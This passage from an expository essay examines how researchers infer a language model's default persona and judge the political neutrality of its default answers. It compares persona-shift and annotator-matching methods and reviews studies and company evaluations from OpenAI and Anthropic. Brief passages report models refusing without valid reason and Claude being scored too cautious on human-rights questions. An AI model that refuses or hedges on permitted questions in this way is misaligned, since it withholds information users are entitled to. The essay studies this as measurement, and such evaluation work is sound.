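The nearest-persona method needs no human answers, so researchers can also use it on open-ended replies. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) used 100 scenarios in which a character called Alex deals with another called Blake. In half of them, Blake has power over Alex, for example as a supervisor who can block a presentation. Five models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote Blake's reply with and without demographic details about the two characters. Tan and Lee converted the replies into embeddings and measured the cosine distance between them, which is zero when they point in the same direction.

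The table shows which of Blake's traits gave the smallest average distance from the default reply, and in how many models. The last column gives the probability that at least that many models would have the same nearest trait if each model's nearest trait were random.

| Attribute | Nearest trait | Models out of 5 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Able-bodied | 5 | 1% |
| Religion | Atheist | 4 | 3% |
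| Age | Middle-aged | 4 | 14% |
| Nationality | Native-born | 4 | 14% |
| Race | Caucasian | 3 | 29% |
| Politics | Centrist | 3 | 63% |
| Appearance | Average-looking | 3 | 63% |
| Gender | Male, female (tied) | 2 each | – |

Tan and Lee conclude that the models default to middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheistic men with centrist views. The agreement on "able-bodied" and "atheist" is unlikely to be due to chance, but three models agreeing on "centrist" is weak evidence. On gender, male and female tied for Blake, and only Alex's result favoured "male". However, a reader might have guessed most of the nearest traits in advance, which makes the whole pattern more convincing than its weakest rows.

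Two replies can be a small distance apart and still differ in quality. When a judge model compared the replies with the default ones, in all five models the religious pairing that did worst had an atheist Blake.

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) used personas that describe the user. In April and May 2025, the researchers gave 300 human-written, first-person accounts of emotional experiences to Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They combined ages, genders and cultures into 315 personas, some of which left out one or more attributes. Each model named the emotion in the account and, in a separate task, wrote a reply. The researchers converted the named emotion into intensities of eight basic emotions, such as anger. They scored the replies from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy, including exploration, which means asking about feelings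 the user has not mentioned.

The personas that moved the models furthest from their defaults were often from Confucian cultures, under 18 or gender-queer. When the researchers added only a culture to the prompt, the Confucian persona lowered exploration by 0.23 to 0.84 points, depending on the model.

Which persona was closest to the default answers depended on the measure. In all four models, the persona from Protestant Europe changed the intensity of anger less than the one from an English-speaking culture. The order was reversed for exploration. In GPT-4o mini, for example, the Protestant European persona lowered exploration by 0.44 and the English-speaking one by 0.07. An average shift near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions, and pooling may have hidden such shifts in Lee and colleagues' inertia study.

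### Both methods on the same annotators

Schäfer and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models. For matching, they estimated how the distance between a model's default rating and an annotator's rating varied with the annotator's race, age and other characteristics. For the nearest-persona method, they measured how far each persona moved the model's ratings. The table compares the results for race, in points on a five-point scale.

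| Model and task | Extra distance from Black annotators, relative to White ones | Extra shift from a Black persona, relative to a White one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Matching shows a lean towards White annotators in every row. The nearest-persona method shows almost none, so someone who used only that method would have missed it. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, since only the first adjusts for annotators' other characteristics.

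The two methods also gave different results for age. Both models' default offensiveness ratings were further from those of older annotators, by about 0.01 points per year of age, or roughly 0.4 points over 40 years, but older personas did not shift the ratings noticeably more than younger ones. For politeness, an annotator's age made no difference to how closely the default ratings matched theirs, while Claude's ratings shifted more with older personas. A non-binary persona shifted GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings more (0.29) than a male (0.18) or female one (0.20), although the model's default ratings were no further from those of non-binary annotators than from those of men. Both methods showed little difference between men and women.

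Many of these effects are weak. The annotators' demographics explained little of the variation in how far the models' answers were from their own, and the persona shifts were about as large as the placebo shifts described earlier. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has a clear default persona. They don't consider the two sets of results contradictory, because a model can represent a group's judgments poorly and its answers may still change little when it is prompted to answer as a member of that group.

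### Does the model assume the nearest persona?

A researcher who concludes that a model assumes the persona that changes its answers least relies on two premises, either of which can be false. The first is that stating an attribute the model already assumes leaves its answers unchanged. The second is that stating any other attribute changes them.

Comparing a model's default answers with its answers under an assigned persona fails when the model ignores the persona. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned personas to five older open models and checked whether the personas showed in their output. Happy and sad personas were easy to recognize, but the models had trouble expressing antagonistic or careless ones. Political personas often produced no visible stance in answers to single questions. If neither a conservative nor a liberal persona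 affects an answer, both answers will look the same as the default.

An attribute's effect may be too small to reveal much about the default. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models choose between cultural norms and personal preferences. Adding age and gender to the prompt changed the decisions less than switching model families did. In Llama, the share of decisions that allowed the personal preference fell from 78.2% to 74.1% when the prompt included both details. If no age or gender changes the answers much, the one that changes them least is a poor guide to whose views the default answers resemble.

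The first premise fails when stating an attribute makes it seem relevant. In the album experiment, which used a 2026 model, Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that "American" moved the answers by a total variation distance of 0.54 and "Spanish" by only 0.10. The model may have assumed an American user by default and still have treated the word "American" as a request for an American answer, so it would be odd to conclude from these distances that it takes its users to be Spanish.

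Stereotypes also increase the distance from the default. In Tan and Lee's experiment, an old Blake addressed a young Alex as "honey" and "kid" in some of the replies furthest from the default. Malik and colleagues found that Llama used the words "filial" and "piety" more often with users from Confucian cultures. Such words mainly show what the model associates with a label. A middle-aged persona may be nearer the default simply because the model has fewer stock phrases for middle age.

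A persona can also be nearest to the default because it lies between the others. Suppose a model supports a tax with probability 0.9 for liberals, 0.5 for centrists and 0.1 for conservatives. If it treats an unknown user as equally likely to be any of the three, its default is the average, 0.5. Adding "centrist" to the prompt then changes nothing, even though the model gave centrists a weight of only one third. Three of the nearest traits in Tan and Lee's results (middle-aged, centrist and average-looking) are each the middle of three options, so a model that averaged over all users could have produced them without assuming any particular person.

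Malik and colleagues asked their models to describe the user even when the prompt contained no persona. The descriptions included professions, behaviour and the topic of the account, but no age, gender or culture. The researchers take this to mean that the models don't explicitly assume a persona, although the models' values are closer to some groups' than to others'. A model's description of a user doesn't prove what influences its answers, but these descriptions don't support the idea of a detailed default person.

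The gender of the people that models invent varies by model. *The Personality Trap* (2026) asked several older models to create personas from answers to a personality test. GPT-3.5 and a Claude 3.5 model created more women, two Llama models created more men, and 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary. Yet in an experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, a non-binary persona shifted GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings more than those of any other model tested. A persona of a kind that a model often invents can therefore still change its answers.

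Researchers can test both premises. If young, middle-aged and old personas all produce the same answers, the model is ignoring age, and it is meaningless to ask which age is closest to the default. Researchers can check whether mentioning an attribute has its own effect by averaging the answers over all its values and comparing that average with the default. If the average over many nationalities is far from the default, part of the shift for "American" may come from mentioning a nationality at all.

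Even if both premises hold, the nearest persona shows only which of the model's portrayals of people its default answers most resemble, and those portrayals may be inaccurate. In the Reddit example, the woman persona moved the model's ratings by 2.27 steps but brought them only 0.15 steps closer to those of the women who had rated the comment.

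## What it would mean for a default to be neutral

"Neutral" has several meanings, and a model's default answers may be neutral in one sense but not in another. One natural reason to call them non-neutral is that they resemble one group's views more than another's.

Suppose someone asks a model whether their country should admit more immigrants. In this invented country, 90 per cent of one party's supporters would say yes, compared with 50 per cent of the other's, and the second party has three times as many supporters. If the model is given the user's party, it answers yes with the matching probability, 0.9 or 0.5, the same values as for the two curry users. If it is given no information about the user, it answers yes 80 per cent of the time. The table applies five senses of "neutral" to this question.

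| Sense of "neutral" | What it requires | Answer about immigration |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | The prompt tells the model nothing about the user | "Yes" 80 per cent of the time |
| Declining to take a side | The model doesn't say which answer is right | Neither yes nor no |
| Presenting the sides evenly | The model treats both cases equally well | The case for and the case against, every time |
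| Matching a population | Each view appears as often as people hold it | "Yes" 60 per cent of the time |
| Equal distance | The output is as far from one group's answers as from the other's | "Yes" 71.5 per cent of the time |

Of the five senses of "neutral", only the lack of user information concerns the prompt rather than the output. A default would be just as neutral in this sense if the model said yes every time.

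A model can present the cases for both sides evenly and leave the choice to the user. It can also refuse to answer, which avoids taking a side but presents neither case, or set out both cases fairly and then recommend one.

If the default matches the population, six users in ten get a yes, four get a no, and each sees only one side. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether such variety is good depends on the task. In factual answers, for instance, it is an error. If a quarter of the population had a false belief about how many immigrants arrived last year, that belief would appear in a quarter of the answers under a matching default.

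### The point between two groups

To find the default that is equally far from both parties, let q be its probability of "yes" and set the KL divergences from 0.9 and 0.5 to q equal. This gives

log₂(q/(1 − q)) = [H(0.5) − H(0.9)] / 0.4 = (1 − 0.469)/0.4 = 1.33

where H is the entropy in bits. The odds of "yes" are therefore about 2.51 to 1, and q is 0.715. Each party's answers are 0.148 bits from this default.

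The result depends on the measure. With total variation distance, the equally distant default is 0.70. With KL divergence in the other order it is 0.73, and with log-odds it is 0.75. The result also depends on there being only two groups. If supporters of a third party had a third probability of saying yes, no default could be equally far from all three, because at most two probabilities, one on each side of the default, can be the same distance from it.

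The equal-distance condition also allows useless defaults. If a model always declines to answer, its output never matches either party's, so its total variation distance from each is 1. The same is true of a model that always presents both cases, if a researcher counts "both" as a separate answer. With either default, any preference that gets the model to say yes or no will seem to have changed its output completely.

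### The argument that no default is neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, draw on political philosophy to argue that no system can be truly neutral. An argument of this kind has three premises:

1. Every answer selects some content, frames it in some way and omits the rest.
2. Every such selection favours some values over others.
3. A default is neutral only if it favours no values.

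It follows that no default is neutral.

The first premise still applies to one-word answers. They leave little room for selection or framing, but whoever wrote the question has already selected which option to offer. Asking whether the country should admit more immigrants, for example, presents a different option than asking whether it should admit fewer.

The second premise is harder to defend for every selection. If a model randomly chooses which case to present first, the order favours neither side over many answers. Fisher and colleagues would reply that a model can be neutral on average and still be biased in a particular answer. They also point out that a bare fact, such as the share of a budget that currently goes to schools, may look like an endorsement of the figure. Whether it does depends on how readers respond, and an experiment could find that some facts influence no one.

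Fisher and colleagues mean to cover refusals too, because they hold that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. This is a claim about consequences, and they say elsewhere that consequences are difficult to evaluate because outcomes are uncertain. If so, it is also difficult to know whom a refusal helps. They add that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent. Neither difficulty shows that a default is biased, and researchers can still compare how a model treats two sides by sampling its answers.

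The third premise is the weakest. A football referee favours the rules of football, so a team that rejects those rules has a complaint, but the referee can still be neutral between two teams that accept them. Fisher and colleagues mention a similar view, that some kinds of neutrality are possible for people who accept that such neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. They also quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The argument therefore rules out a default that is neutral between all values, but not one that treats two specified sides of a particular question alike.

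These objections don't refute their point that moderate views are also a political position. Keeping immigration at its present level is a policy with supporters and opponents, so a model that always recommends it is not neutral.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues consider full neutrality out of reach, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all available systems.

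| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback they note |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Not answering | Can withhold information people need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
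| Uniform neutrality | Responding alike whoever asks | Conflicts with personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own leaning | May reinforce it |
| System transparency | Documenting the system's biases | Users who know about a bias may still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

Refusal and avoidance are ways of declining to take a side, and reasonable pluralism resembles presenting the sides evenly. Uniform neutrality requires the model to give the same answer even when it has information about the user, so leaving that information out is not enough. None of the eight approaches requires the model's answers to match a population or to be equally distant from two groups.

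Uniform and reflective neutrality imply opposite judgments about the effect of preference data. If a model says yes to one party's supporters with probability 0.9 and to the other's with probability 0.5, it misses the uniform standard by 0.4, but the reflective standard requires that difference.

The researchers also classified answers from four older models. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers. Fisher and colleagues had decided that questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights called for a direct answer, so they counted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as too cautious when it presented several views on 68.8% of them. A critic of the declaration might call the same answers neutral. The researchers describe their choices of desired answer as subjective. Their classifications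 are also uncertain, since GPT-4o made them and a small check by two people found 75% agreement.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics from five political slants each. For the topic of the US-Mexico border, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. One charged prompt is a complaint about "racist border militarization" and another is a complaint about an invasion. A grader model checks each answer for five faults and scores it from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The faults are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason.

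OpenAI's standard asks a model to present the sides evenly without taking one, and it counts unjustified refusals as bias. OpenAI also wants the model's reasoning, coverage and facts to stay the same however the prompt is slanted, although the tone may change. A slanted prompt reveals something about the user's politics, so the standard treats any effect of that information on coverage as bias, unless the user asks for only one side.

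OpenAI reports little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, with the largest effect from charged liberal prompts. GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Even the reference answers that the company created to illustrate its standard did not score zero, so comparing a model's score with theirs is more informative than comparing it with zero. The company estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so the figure doesn't measure how often answers to such questions are biased.

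Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. A grader model checks whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so evenness is judged across two answers instead of within one. By this measure, a one-sided essay in favour of immigration is acceptable if a request for the opposite essay gets one of the same quality. A separate measure records how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but only 46% for opposing views, so a model can be even across requests while many of its answers mention only one side.

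Anthropic wants Claude to decline to take a side on controversial topics. One character trait it has used in training describes discussing different perspectives on such topics, including immigration policies, without expressing a personal opinion.

Graders can disagree about how these two senses are related. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, their results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

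Results for different companies' models are also hard to compare. GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness and Llama 4 scored 66%, but Anthropic tested GPT-5 without a system prompt and its own models with one that asks for balanced answers. Anthropic notes that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats the test with the public system prompt and with no system prompt. The model acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of cases with the prompt, up from 59.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Even-handedness improved most without the prompt, especially in tasks such as persuasive essays, where Opus 4.8 had more often attached disclaimers to only one side.

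Both companies tested their models mainly on American politics, where neutrality has become a political issue. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 executive order against the government's use of "woke" AI and says it was unclear how companies could comply. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* sees a training trait about respecting traditional values as a sign that the company is following current political demands. The trait is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before the order.

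Researchers can also let users judge whether a model is neutral. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral, and users trusted them more. Such ratings measure perceived neutrality, which depends on who the users are. In the invented country, supporters of the larger party might see a default of 0.5 as neutral, while supporters of the smaller party might see it as hostile to immigration.

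### Matching the answers to a survey

Anyone who wants a default to match a population needs to know what the population thinks. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Americans in opinion polls. Durmus and colleagues did the same for other countries, using the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. Both teams treated the probabilities a model gave to the answer options as its distribution of opinion. Durmus and colleagues found that models often put most of their probability on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out.

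*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that the result depends heavily on how researchers elicit the distribution. Its questions came from the two earlier projects and from a new set about which books people would like to read. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats or women, so most of the targets were again demographic or political stand-ins for preferences. The table shows the average total variation distance between a model's distribution and the group's real one.

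| How the model expresses the distribution | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer option | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| A sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Percentages stated in the text | 0.229 | 0.244 |

A guess that ignores the group and gives every option the same probability would have a distance of 0.363. Both models did worse than this by the first method and better by the other two. Part of the distance for the sequences comes from their length, since even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. These models are old, and they were imitating groups rather than giving their default answers, but comparing defaults with a survey involves the same choice of method.

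Meister and colleagues conclude that answer probabilities have made models look less aligned with people than they are. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to predict a survey, but the percentages a model states for a population do not measure the model's own default. If a model correctly states that 60 per cent of the population would say yes but itself says yes every time, its rate of yes answers is 40 percentage points above the population's. Its answer probabilities would show this gap.

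#### Which people and which year

A survey of the country's adults leaves out people abroad who hope to immigrate, although the policy affects them most. For a model with users in many countries, the result also depends on how much weight each country gets, as it does with an average baseline. The company could survey its own users instead, but they may be younger or richer than their neighbours.

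The choice of questions also affects the distances. Meister and colleagues used questions on which groups or countries disagree strongly. On such questions, a default close to one group's answers will be far from another's, so the distances are weak evidence about less divisive topics.

Opinions also change. If support for more immigration in the invented country fell from 60 to 45 per cent, a default that had matched the population would be 0.15 away, even though the model had not changed. A researcher comparing several models should use the same survey for all of them and report its year. A claim that a model represents people today needs a recent survey and will go out of date. Tests of even-handedness have a similar problem. Anthropic gave all its pairs equal weight, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion or another measure of their importance.

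### A measure or a norm

Researchers can measure the effect of preference data without settling what a neutral default would be. Using a default as a baseline doesn't imply that it is how the model ought to respond. The baseline only has to stay fixed, be open to inspection and suit the question. For a company that wants to know what would change if it told the model which party each user supports, the right baseline is the current default of 80 per cent, even if that default is biased.

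Anthropic calls the behaviour of Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt its "baseline behavior", using "baseline" to mean a point of comparison. It also publishes a norm, a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and promises to report where the model's behaviour departs from it. By the company's own standard, departing from the constitution is a fault, but differing from the baseline is not in itself.

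The defence fails when someone treats distance from the default as bias. The next table compares the same answers for the first party's supporters (0.9) and the second's (0.5) with both the default (0.8) and the population's value (0.6).

| Baseline probability of "yes" | Shift for first party | Shift for second party | Reward needed for first party | Reward needed for second party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
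| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.81β | 1.39β |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.79β | 0.41β |

The second party's preferences seem to distort the model's answers three times as much as the first party's when we measure from the default, but less than the first party's when we measure from the population. Both sets of distances are correct, but neither shows which answers are biased without a separate reason to treat its baseline as the right answer.

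It is also a mistake to read the distance as a measure of how hard a user is to serve. The last two columns apply this to preference training, with the reference model as the baseline. They show the difference in reward between "yes" and "no" needed for the optimum to reach each party's probability, where β is again the strength of the penalty. With a reference model at 0.8, the second party's supporters seem harder to serve only because the reference model started closer to the first party.

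The choice of default can affect the answers people get. Suppose a developer prevents any preference from shifting the probability of "yes" by more than 0.2 from the default of 0.8. The first party's supporters still get answers that fully reflect their views, while the second party's supporters get a yes 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. With a default of 0.6, the same limit would give the first party's supporters a yes only 80 per cent of the time and leave the second party's answers unaffected.
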